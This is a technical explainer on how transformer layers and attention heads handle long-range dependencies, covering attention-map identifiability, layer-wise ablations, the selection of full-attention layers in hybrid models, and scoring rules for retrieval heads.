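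Two such networks that compute the same function therefore have identical attention maps in every layer, on every input. This is consistent with the proof that one head's output on a long text does not determine its attention map, because that proof allows any valid row of weights for that text. In these networks, the same score matrix must produce the weights for all inputs, and changing it to get a different map on one text would change the network's output on others.

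### Why later layers are harder to see

Konda's proof starts with inputs in which all tokens are the same vector m. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector, so the network outputs Lm whatever its attention scores are. The outputs for different choices of m therefore determine L.

To recover the scores, Konda moves the tokens slightly apart. Take two tokens, m + εz and m − εz, where ε is small. After one softmax layer with score matrix M, and leaving the value map until the end, their mean and half their difference are approximately

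mean ≈ m + ε²(mᵀMz)z

half-difference ≈ ε³(zᵀMz)z

The mean shifts by an amount proportional to ε², and this shift reveals M. But the difference between the tokens shrinks from order ε to order ε³, so the next layer receives two almost identical vectors. That layer's effect on the mean is proportional to the square of the smaller difference, or ε⁶. The third layer's effect is of order ε¹⁸ and the fourth's is of order ε⁵⁴.

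Suppose each token is a single number, every layer's score matrix is 1, and the two inputs are 1.1 and 0.9. The effects shrink as follows.

| Layer | Shift in the mean | Half-difference after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.00997 | 0.00099 |
| 2 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding the third layer's shift to a mean of about 1 changes nothing.

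With exact arithmetic, one can still tell the layers apart. Once one knows the first layer, one can calculate its whole effect and subtract it. The largest remaining term then comes from the second layer, and the process repeats. Konda also states that this requires the function's Taylor series around an all-zero input up to degree 3, 7, 19 and 55 for networks of one, two, three and four layers, respectively. No term of lower degree depends on the last layer's scores.

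A layer can also erase all differences between tokens. If its score matrix is zero, it gives every token the same weight, so all its outputs are the same average. Every later layer then averages identical vectors and leaves them unchanged. In a three-layer network whose second layer has a zero score matrix, the third layer's score matrix can take any value without changing the output, so neither more inputs nor higher precision would reveal it. The third layer's attention map is still known, because identical tokens always get equal weights. But the output doesn't reveal how that layer would attend if an experiment restored the differences between its inputs.

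### Measuring the loss of sensitivity

Few layers collapse completely, but Konda shows that layers close to collapse are also hard to identify. If every layer's query and key matrices are proportional to a small number t, the outputs respond to small changes in the first four layers' queries and keys at rates proportional to t, t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³, respectively. Halving t therefore makes the response to changes in the fourth layer about 9 × 10¹⁵ times weaker. Calculations at 110-digit precision gave exponents of 1.000, 5.002, 17.001 and 53.001. At t = 0.02, the weakest response was 3.86 × 10⁻⁹².

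An ordinary numerical test can misclassify such weak effects as true redundancy. Konda examined a three-layer network with 96 parameters, in which 52 independent combinations of parameters affect the function and 44 do not. A standard test that ignores effects below 10⁻¹⁰ of the largest found only 40 of the 52, missing all 12 that belong to the last layer.

Noise makes recovery harder still. In a two-layer example, Konda estimated one number in the last layer from a single noisy output, assuming everything else was known. With noise of 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰, the typical error was 0.5% of the true value. With noise of 1.57 × 10⁻⁷, it was 131%, so the estimate was useless even though the exact function determines the number uniquely.

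These rates apply when the scores are close to zero, which makes attention nearly uniform. Konda did no experiments on trained networks and leaves open how often such weak sensitivity occurs in them.

### From the theorem to language models

Konda's networks lack several parts of an ordinary transformer, including residual connections, feed-forward layers, multiple heads and the causal mask. Residual connections matter most for the proof. They preserve the old hidden states, so the difference between two nearly identical tokens no longer has to shrink from ε to ε³. This should make later layers easier to detect, but every layer could then shift the mean at order ε², and the proof would need another way to separate the layers' effects.

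Henry and colleagues believe that almost all networks with unnormalized attention would remain identifiable with residual connections. Shahverdi and colleagues say that residual connections reduce identifiability, because a layer whose added part is zero passes its input through unchanged, which changes the network's effective depth. Both may be right, since a result about almost all networks can exclude such special cases.

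The theorem also requires closer agreement than any behavioural test. It applies only when two networks give exactly the same output vectors for all inputs in some region around zero, including vectors that correspond to no word. The bracket models only had to choose the right token on a limited set of strings, and they also had feed-forward layers and residual connections, so their varied attention is compatible with Konda's result.

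Suppose two training runs of a language model both answer "the letter" when asked what Anna went back for, but only one has a head that attends from "it" to "letter". The two models may reach the answer in different ways, so their agreement doesn't show that either attention map is misleading. Testing them on longer or stranger stories may reveal that they compute different functions, as testing on strings of several hundred brackets did for models that all seemed nearly perfect on short strings.

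## Limiting long-range attention one layer at a time

Models can give the same answers while attending differently, so each model has to be tested to find which layers it needs for long-range attention. A direct test is to stop one layer from attending far back and see which answers go wrong. In Anna's story, "letter" is 48 tokens before "it". If layer 18 can attend only to the last 32 tokens, its heads can't reach "letter" directly. No other layer is changed. The limit is imposed by setting the scores of tokens further back to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. The first few tokens should stay visible because they serve as attention sinks.

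Most published experiments are coarser. They limit long-range attention in many layers at once, disturb the hidden states that the layers attend to, or replace full attention with linear attention. Some researchers also retrain the model afterwards, which changes what the result means.

If a trained model gives wrong answers when layer 18 can't attend far back, it may have needed that layer to find the letter, or the limit may have given later layers inputs unlike any in training. Retraining with the limit in place removes the unfamiliar inputs, but it also lets other layers learn to find the letter instead. If the retrained model answers correctly, a model of this design can do without long-range attention in layer 18, even if the original model depended on it.

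### Training with long memory in only some layers

In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, Rae and Razavi (2020) trained models with long-range attention limited in some layers. They used Transformer-XL, a causal model that processes text in segments and keeps a memory of earlier hidden states for each layer. Their main model had 24 layers and learned to predict Enwik8, a Wikipedia dataset in which each character is a token. The long memories held 2,304 positions in training and 6,000 in testing. Rae and Razavi shortened the memory to 128 positions in some layers, which left the number of parameters unchanged.

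The model's prediction error was 0.985 bits per character with long memory in all 24 layers, and 0.992 with long memory in only four evenly spaced layers. Twelve long memories worked as well as 24 if they were evenly spaced or in the last twelve layers, but twelve in the first twelve layers did worse than a single long memory in the last layer. Four in the middle layers gave an error of 1.01, so some long memory near the top was useful.

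An 18-layer model trained on WikiText-103, where the tokens are words, showed the same pattern. Perplexity also measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Layers with long memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 18.3 |
| 3, evenly spaced | 18.4 |
| Last 3 | 18.6 |
| First 3 | 20.1 |

Rae and Razavi suggest that a model should combine nearby characters into words and names before it searches for earlier occurrences of them. This is plausible because the first layer's memory holds only representations of single characters. They also cite an earlier Transformer-XL variant that learned how far each head should attend, with shorter spans in its lower layers.

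Limiting attention could even improve predictions. When four evenly spaced layers had long memories, the error was lowest, at 0.974, with memories of about 512 positions in the other 20 layers. The paper's abstract attributes the improvement to shorter attention in the lower layers, but this experiment spread the short memories over the whole stack.

The distances are short by current standards. On Enwik8, 2,304 characters are roughly 400 words, and 128 characters are about 20. Rae and Razavi trained each configuration only once, so differences as small as 0.1 in perplexity may be noise. Since they retrained every model, the results show where a few long memories are most useful, but not that an ordinary Transformer-XL leaves the memories of its lower layers unused.

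### Removing the distant text

In a trained model, one can remove the distant text without changing the attention mechanism. One runs the model on a long passage and records the hidden state of a token near the end after every layer, then runs the model again on only the last few tokens of the passage. If the token's two hidden states are nearly the same after layer 3, the missing text had little influence on it up to that layer.

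Interpretability researchers did this with passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They subtracted the average hidden state from each hidden state, then compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. When they kept five tokens, the similarity was highest in the first layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly levelled off. Because it was below 1 even in the first layer, they concluded that early layers only partly specialise in local processing.

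Similarity could fall with depth simply because each layer adds more context to a state that the current token dominates at first. To test this, the researchers also ran the model on the current token alone. Even after the first layer, keeping five tokens gave a much higher similarity than keeping one, which shows that the earliest layers already use nearby tokens.

The result also depended on the kind of token. With ten tokens kept, the similarity after the first layer was very high for most words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "of", and low for punctuation. This pattern may partly be an artefact, because some models use an early full stop or newline as an attention sink, and cutting the text can change which token that is.

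A reader disputed the main conclusion because the curves for five and ten tokens fell almost together. If early layers handled nearby tokens and later layers handled distant ones, the ten-token curve should have stayed high for longer. But it also fell mostly in the early layers, which suggests that information from more than ten tokens back enters there too. The reply was that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence, and that the hypothesis was about early layers attending less to text 100 tokens back. The reader then asked why there was no curve for a longer cutoff.

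The objection seems right about these curves, which can't show how layers treat text 100 tokens back because no run kept only the last 100 tokens. Anna's story would need one run on the last 40 tokens, which leaves out "letter", and another on the last 60. The first layer where the hidden states at "it" differ between the two runs is the first that the removed text affects. Even then, the information may have been relayed through tokens in between.

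### Disturbing the earlier tokens

Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, kept the whole text but changed the hidden states available to later layers, without retraining. In some runs, they froze the earlier tokens at layer k, so all later layers attended to the hidden states from that layer. In others, they replaced these hidden states with random vectors of the same length or shuffled versions of the originals. The table gives the depth from which each change did little or no harm. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B are general-purpose models with 32 layers each, and Llemma 7B specialises in mathematics.

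| Task and model | Freezing | Random or shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capital cities, three general models | about 15 | 20–25 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 25–27 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Yi 6B | 25 | at no depth |
| Questions about a paragraph, Mistral 7B | 30 | at no depth |
| Single-digit arithmetic, Llemma 7B | 16 | last tenth of the stack |

Ben Artzy and Schwartz infer two phases, in which the lower layers gather information from earlier tokens and the upper layers process it at the current one. The two columns show that, in the arithmetic task, freezing the earlier tokens was harmless from layer 16, but replacing them with random vectors did harm almost to the top layer. So the layers in between were still reading from the earlier tokens, although those tokens needed no further processing. When Ben Artzy and Schwartz skipped the attention step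 from some layer onward, arithmetic accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they started from.

In a related test on capital cities, replacing the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another question changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" only when done in roughly the bottom two-thirds of the layers.

These depths apply to context in general, because the experiments disturbed every earlier token, near or far. A question about a capital city is also too short to test long-range dependencies. Such a test would disturb only tokens beyond a chosen distance, such as 1,000 positions back. Random vectors may also do damage because the model's training didn't include such inputs, so failure at some depth is weaker evidence than success.

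Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how strongly later tokens depend on each layer's work at earlier ones. They chose a position in a grade-school mathematics problem and skipped one layer at that position and all positions before it. At the later positions, they compared what each higher layer added to the hidden state with and without the skip:

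relative change = ‖normal addition − addition after the skip‖ / ‖normal addition‖

When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers, they recorded the largest change over all positions and ten problems, so even a rare effect should have been visible. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the upper half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The upper layers still mattered for predictions at the current position. The researchers conclude that these layers mostly refine the next-token prediction.

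Skipping a layer at "letter" removes what that layer would have added there, but doesn't stop the layer from reading "letter" when processing "it". If layer 60 reads information that layer 30 stored at "letter", skipping layer 60 at "letter" doesn't prevent this.

They also tested reading from earlier tokens more directly, by replacing one token's hidden state at a given layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an average hidden state. Above the middle of the stack, this had little effect on the answers to a simple arithmetic question and a question with two reasoning steps. The upper half evidently took little from earlier tokens in these two short examples. That may not hold for long texts, since the heads that recall distant tokens in two Qwen3 models are almost all in the upper half.

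### Restoring full attention to one layer

Much of the current evidence comes from attempts to make models more efficient by converting them into hybrids, which keep full attention in only a few layers. Engineers therefore have to decide which layers need it most.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, converted Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28. They first trained a copy of each model, the student, with linear attention in every layer. It learned to imitate the original's hidden states on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and its predictions on another 600 million. Then they restored full attention to a single layer, repeated the training and measured how closely the student's predictions matched the original's. They did this separately for each layer l and scored it as

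importance(l) = −average KL(original ‖ student with full attention in layer l)

The KL divergence is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Li and colleagues kept full attention in the layers with the highest scores and trained the resulting hybrid in the same way.

They tested the hybrids on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts, using texts of under 10,000 tokens.

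| Layers with full attention | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 12.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 33% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| All (original model) | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Scores on five commonsense benchmarks with short texts barely changed. A model with only one full attention layer scored close to the original, and a Qwen student whose layers could attend to only 16 tokens also did well. Unchanged scores on such benchmarks after limiting a layer therefore provide almost no evidence about long-range dependencies.

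With a quarter of the layers kept, and counting from 0, the selected layers were, from most to least important:

- Qwen2.5-3B: 20, 32, 33, 21, 22, 25, 17, 19, 5
- Llama-3.2-3B: 14, 8, 5, 12, 15, 13, 2

Seven of Qwen's nine layers are in the upper half of the stack, while five of Llama's seven are in the lower half. The two models have no common depth for long-range attention, even though they are similar in size and were tested with the same procedure.

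The Qwen hybrid also found a target passage in 99.4% of much longer texts (65,536 tokens), compared with 100% for the original. At 131,072 tokens, its success rate fell to 68.4%, while the original's was 95.4%, so a set of layers that is sufficient at one distance may not be sufficient at another.

Several of the selected layers are neighbours. Li and colleagues tested whether neighbouring layers were redundant by penalising choices close to layers already selected. On RULER texts of 4,096 tokens, the more scattered sets scored 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the original selection. The neighbours apparently improved the score in combination, an effect that scoring each layer separately can't measure.

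### Adding a layer or taking one away

Li and colleagues compared many ways of choosing which layers keep full attention. For Llama with 25% full attention, the RULER score ranged from 0.20 to 0.75 across all the strategies, and from 0.42 to 0.75 across the six that involved training replacement layers. Evenly spaced layers scored 0.46. All these hybrids had the same number of full attention layers and went through the same final training.

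Li and colleagues selected full-attention layers in two ways, using the same KL measure for both. They added full attention to an all-linear student, and they also started from full attention everywhere and converted the least important layer to linear attention at each step. For Llama, adding selected layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15, while removing left layers 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 12 and 13. The sets share four layers, but the first scored 0.75 and the second 0.50. Layer 0 ranked as the most important layer by removal and 26th of 28 by addition.

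An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that only layers 12 and 14 matter for answering questions about Anna's letter. In one model, either layer can fetch the letter on its own. In another, layer 12 prepares a query that layer 14 needs, so both must have full attention. The figures are the share of correct answers.

| Full attention in | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
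|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Layer 12 only | 90% | 10% |
| Layer 14 only | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

If either layer is enough, adding one to the all-linear model gains 80 points, but removing one from the full model loses nothing. If both are needed, adding one gains nothing, but removing one loses 80 points. Each procedure therefore makes the layers look essential in one case and useless in the other. Layer 0 of Llama may be useful mainly in combination with other layers.

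Seven other strategies skipped a layer's attention step in the finished model and measured the damage to retrieval performance, predictions or hidden states. For Llama, all seven ranked layer 0 first. The hybrids built from these rankings scored only 0.20 to 0.61. Skipping the step removes attention to nearby tokens as well as distant ones, so a layer can look essential because it attends to nearby tokens. Linear attention can often handle those tokens, in which case the layer has little need for full attention.

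Which layers rank as most important also depends on how damage is measured. When Li and colleagues scored added layers by the squared error in hidden states instead of the KL divergence, Llama's last four layers ranked highest, and the hybrid scored 0.42. Hidden states tend to have larger norms in deeper layers, as Csordás and colleagues observed in Llama 3.1 70B, so errors in the last layers may have dominated the total for that reason alone.

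Even the type of linear attention changed the ranking. Li and colleagues used gated linear attention, which lets old contents of the state decay, and Gated DeltaNet, which can also overwrite specific contents. For Qwen with 25% full attention, the selections made with the two types shared about six of nine layers. A ranking made with one type can also work worse for that type than a ranking made with the other. A student with gated linear attention scored 0.69 with the layers selected using gated linear attention, but 0.84 with those selected using Gated DeltaNet.

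### Four selections for one model

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, argue that researchers should choose the layers jointly. Their method, FlashMorph, gives every layer both kinds of attention and mixes the results with a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × linear attention

The gates start at 1, and all other weights stay fixed. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the hidden states close to those of the original model, while a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes them towards zero. The training texts have 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and contain ten random sequences of words that the model must repeat at the end. The layers with the largest gates keep full attention.

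FlashMorph was compared with KL-guided selection, with HALO, which replaces one layer at a time, and with PostNAS. Nvidia's *Jet-Nemotron* (2025) introduced PostNAS, which freezes a trained model's MLP weights, trains a network with both full attention and an alternative in each layer, and then searches for the best combination for a given task. The paper reports that learning where to put full attention raised accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU by about three points. The selected layers can depend on the task. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, retrieval needed full attention in layers 15 and 20, whereas sliding-window attention was useful for MMLU.

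Lan and colleagues applied all four selections to Qwen3-1.7B, keeping 7 of its 28 layers. The recall score is the average accuracy on three tasks that require finding facts in a text. The original model scored 67.9.

| Selection | With Gated DeltaNet | Recall | With gated linear attention | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMorph | 1, 6, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 70.2 | 1, 3, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 67.7 |
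| KL-guided | 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 69.6 | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 58.7 |
| HALO | 2, 3, 6, 11, 14, 21, 25 | 67.9 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 25 | 53.1 |
| PostNAS | 0, 6, 9, 11, 19, 21, 25 | 67.7 | 0, 6, 9, 11, 19, 21, 25 | 68.5 |

With Gated DeltaNet, the four sets share only layers 6, 11 and 21 and together include 15 different layers, but their recall scores are within 2.5 points of one another. With gated linear attention, no layer is in all four sets, and the KL-guided and HALO sets don't overlap. The PostNAS and FlashMorph sets share only layers 11 and 21, but their scores differ by less than a point. Quite different placements of full attention can evidently support the same behaviour after retraining.

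The choice of layers matters more at long distances. In a further test, models with a third type of linear attention in the converted layers had to find a target in 128,000 tokens of text. In the hardest version, they succeeded in 94.4% of cases with FlashMorph's selection, 57.2% with PostNAS's, 16.4% with evenly spaced layers and 9.4% with the KL-guided selection.

But joint selection wasn't always better. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlashMorph put eight of its twelve full attention layers among the lowest nine, while HALO put only two there. On a needle test of medium difficulty with 128,000 tokens, HALO's selection succeeded in 61.2% of cases and FlashMorph's in 21.4%. On the hardest version, FlashMorph's selection did better, with 24.6% against HALO's 12.0%.

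### Saying that one layer carries long-range dependencies

The evidence that layer 21 of Qwen3-1.7B carries long-range dependencies is fairly good. All four methods selected it with Gated DeltaNet. With gated linear attention, three selected it, and HALO ranked it eighth, just below the cut. Whether layer 0 counts as carrying such dependencies depends on the procedure. PostNAS ranked it first, but KL-guided selection with Gated DeltaNet ranked it 26th of 28.

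A more defensible claim would specify which other layers had full attention, what replaced it elsewhere, whether the model was retrained, and the task and distance. For example, one could say that restoring full attention to layer 21, with all other layers linear and retrained, brought predictions closer to the original model's than restoring it to any other layer did. That would show where full attention is useful in a hybrid model, but not that layer 21 fetched the distant tokens in the original, because the conversion also changed the other layers.

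Such a claim also applies only to one version of the model's weights. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned converted hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems. In the 9-billion-parameter version of HypeNet, a family of such hybrids, success on a retrieval test with 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Restoring the query and key weights from before fine-tuning in the full attention layers raised it to 19.6%, with little loss in mathematics performance. On a harder retrieval test of the same length, the 2-billion-parameter version fell from 23.4% to 10.6%, then rose to 30.2% when the same weights were restored.

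Zhou and colleagues also tried restoring the old value weights, which don't affect where a head attends, instead of the query and key weights. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this made retrieval worse than in the unmodified fine-tuned model in three of four tests and better in one. Restoring the query and key weights improved all four, so much of the loss evidently came from a change in where the layers attended. In the 5-billion-parameter version, the mean attention distance fell in 25 of the 32 heads of layer 33, the most affected layer. The calculation included the first token, which acts as an attention sink, so weaker attention to it may explain part of the fall.

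Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, without worked reasoning, mostly preserved or improved long-range retrieval in the two HypeNet models that Zhou and colleagues tested. A layer ranking made before reasoning training may therefore not hold afterwards, even if the architecture stays the same.

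## Finding the heads that fetch distant tokens

Even if layer 21 needs full attention, most of its heads may not. In a typical layer, a few heads fetch content from far back while the others attend to nearby tokens or the first token, and averaging over all the heads can hide those few. Llama-3.2 3B has 24 heads per layer. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on "letter" and the others put none there, the layer's average is 0.0375. If each head instead puts 0.05 on the word, the average is higher, although no head attends strongly to it.

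*Full Attention Strikes Back* tested how many heads in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model need distant text. About 15% of the heads kept access to all earlier tokens, and the rest could attend only to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. After brief retraining, the model scored 85.5 on RULER texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original. RazorAttention, an older method that needs no retraining, scored 85.1 with the same share of unrestricted heads. Reducing the share to 10% lowered accuracy on several tests. These results concern much longer distances than the 48 tokens in Anna's story, which every head could still reach.

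### Scoring a head by what it copies

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the usual way to find such heads. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating it. For each token the model generated, they looked up the earlier token on which a head put its largest weight. The head counts as copying if that earlier token is in the needle and is the same as the generated one. Its retrieval score is

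score = needle tokens copied / tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "The letter is behind Anna's clock", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly.

| Generated token | Where the head's largest weight is | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| The | First token of the text | No |
| letter | "letter" in the needle | Yes |
| is | "is" in the unrelated text | No |
| behind | "behind" in the needle | Yes |
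| Anna's | "letter" in the needle | No |
| clock | "clock" in the needle | Yes |

The score is 3/6 = 0.5. If the head scores 0.1 and 0 in two other tests, its average across the three tests is 0.2. Wu and colleagues classified a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. They ran about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

The score doesn't depend on how large the largest weight is. A head that puts a weight of 0.05 on "clock" and less on every other token gets the same credit as one that puts 0.95 there.

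### What happens when these heads are masked

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. They put the share of retrieval heads at under 5%, although their detailed counts range from about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

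Masking more heads changed the errors. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. With only the strongest heads masked, a model's output might include the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, the model produced a fluent but made-up answer, such as going to the beach.

The same heads mattered outside the needle test. In Mistral 7B, masking them lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking had little effect when the model answered exam questions directly, but a large effect when it wrote out its reasoning first, probably because it then had to refer back to the question.

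Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found similar heads in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where they made up 4% to 9% of all attention heads. Masking 87 of them in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy on a needle test from 100% to 0%. Masking 58 heads in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it only to 58%. In both models, masking the same number of random heads had no effect.

If masking a model's retrieval heads only partly impairs retrieval, other heads may have taken over. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, report that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen3-8B. They suggest that Qwen's unmasked heads compensate for the masked ones. They trained each model to prefer its normal responses to those it gave with its retrieval heads masked. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama's average score on a long-context benchmark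 by 2.28 points and Qwen's by 0.89. Llama also gained 0.64 points when random heads were masked instead, so part of its improvement came from the training method itself.

### Other scoring rules find other heads

Copying is only one part of retrieval, since a model must also work out which passage answers the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question to the relevant passage:

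score = (1 / tokens in the question) × total attention from the question's tokens to the passage

The query-focused heads were chosen with 70 examples from a benchmark on remembering long conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads almost destroyed performance on the needle test, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage. The copying score therefore missed heads that the model needed even for copying.

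A head can attend strongly to the right passage and just as strongly to a wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compare the two. If s⁺ is the attention to the relevant passage, sᵢ the attention to each irrelevant one and t a constant, then

score = exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/t)]

With t = 0.1, a head that gives attention of 0.5 each to the relevant passage and one irrelevant passage scores 0.5. A head that gives them 0.3 and 0.05 scores 0.92, although it attends less to the relevant passage. Eight heads chosen this way ranked documents by relevance better on average than eight query-focused heads in all four models of the main comparison.

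Neither rule considers what the head adds to the hidden state. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) multiply each token's contribution to the head's output, aⱼTⱼ, by the vector u that the model uses to score the correct answer word:

φⱼ = u · (aⱼTⱼ)

In the paper's example, the answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One head gives it a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while the other gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score. A head's final score is the sum of φⱼ over the needle minus the average for an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

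The test used questions that require understanding the needle instead of repeating it. In Qwen3-8B, masking the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Masking 50 copying heads reduced it only to 0.292. Arithmetic and recall of general facts stayed near normal, so the masking had not simply disabled the model.

The value vectors explain only part of this advantage. When Gema and colleagues still compared the needle with other text but selected heads using attention weights alone, masking the top 50 heads reduced the overlap to 0.148. In Gemma-3 27B, masking 20 heads selected this way reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method.

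### How deep the heads are

The scoring rule has to be known before one can compare depths. In the table, 0% is the first layer and 100% the last.

| Model | How researchers chose the heads | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | Removing a single head harms retrieval | Layers 8 and 10 of 32, about 25–30% |
| Mistral 7B | Oskin's copying rule, on novels | Mostly layers 15–22 of 32, about 50–70% |
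| Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B | Contrastive score | Middle layers |
| Two Qwen3 models, 30B | Attention between two copies of a needle | Almost all above 50% |
| Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3 27B | Contribution to the answer word | Mostly late layers |

The lowest case comes from *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which tested LLaMA-1 on looking up values by their keys. Removing any one head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by at most 0.05, so no single head was essential. The Qwen3 models also have exceptions, such as a retrieval head in layer 2 of 48 that *Full Attention Strikes Back* examines more closely.

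*AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026) measured whole layers instead of heads, using questions that require several facts. In Llama-3.2 3B, the layers that best identified the relevant paragraphs were mostly in the second half. Earlier layers tended to find the fact the model could look up first, and later layers found the facts that depended on it. Depth may therefore reflect the order of the steps, as it did when Qwen3-8B followed a chain through a short program. The measure averages attention over all heads in a layer, so it could miss a layer with one very accurate head.

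Different rules can select heads at different depths, even in the same model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the contrastive score selects heads in the middle layers, while *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found language-specific retrieval heads mostly in the final layers. A plausible reason is that the contrastive score measures attention while the model processes the question, but copying happens when it generates the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fu, Do and colleagues also measured attention from the question and found the best layers higher up.

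Tran and colleagues removed the upper half of the layers and found that the ranking of documents hardly changed. A layer's attention doesn't depend on the layers above it, so removing the upper half cannot affect heads in the lower half. The result confirms that the selected heads are mostly in the lower half, but it doesn't show that the model could answer a question without the upper half.

Gema and colleagues' rule may favour late layers because it counts only a head's direct effect on the answer word. It largely misses what a head in layer 10 contributes through a head in layer 30. They checked this by activation swapping in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3 12B. The ten most important heads were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3 12B were in the original top ten. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general depth of these heads than for which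 heads they are.

Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on text length. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) studied models that process both text and images. At 128,000 tokens, 71% of the text retrieval heads were the same as at 8,000. The heads found only at 8,000 tokens were at layer 33.1 on average, and those found only at 128,000 were at layer 52.4. An investigator should therefore look for retrieval heads at the distance being studied, even though the heads with the longest mean attention distance stayed the same across text lengths in Qwen2.5-7B.

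Training can also create retrieval ability in other heads. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) trained selected heads to rank passages. Heads from layers 17–24 worked about as well as heads from layers 28–35, but heads from layers 10–17 did clearly worse. The heads selected in layers 17–24 overlapped little with the original query-focused heads.

### The active heads change from word to word

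The group of heads that copy text can change from token to token, and an average score can hide this. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B that copied at least part of the needle in every test, but weaker heads responded only to certain words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored heads separately for each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13 heads copied per step on average, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once.

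The overlap between consecutive steps is the number of heads active at both, divided by the number active at either. It was 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.51 in the five models tested. If 13 heads are active at each of two steps, an overlap of 0.28 means only about six are active at both.

Lin and colleagues then ran the model once at each step to see which heads copied, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This lowered accuracy on the needle test much more than masking a similar number of heads from a fixed list. Masking 20 of the active heads at each step reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, even though some heads from the fixed list became active in their place.

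The comparison favours the changing set because the researchers chose it after seeing which heads had found the right token. The changing set also includes many more distinct heads over a whole answer. The experiment shows that a fixed list leaves out heads that matter for particular words, but it doesn't show that the heads on the list are unimportant.

### Position encoding and head width

Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. As *Full Attention Strikes Back* sets out, the score between two tokens that are Δ positions apart, leaving out the scaling factor, is

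score = Σᵢ [aᵢ cos(ωᵢΔ) + bᵢ sin(ωᵢΔ)]

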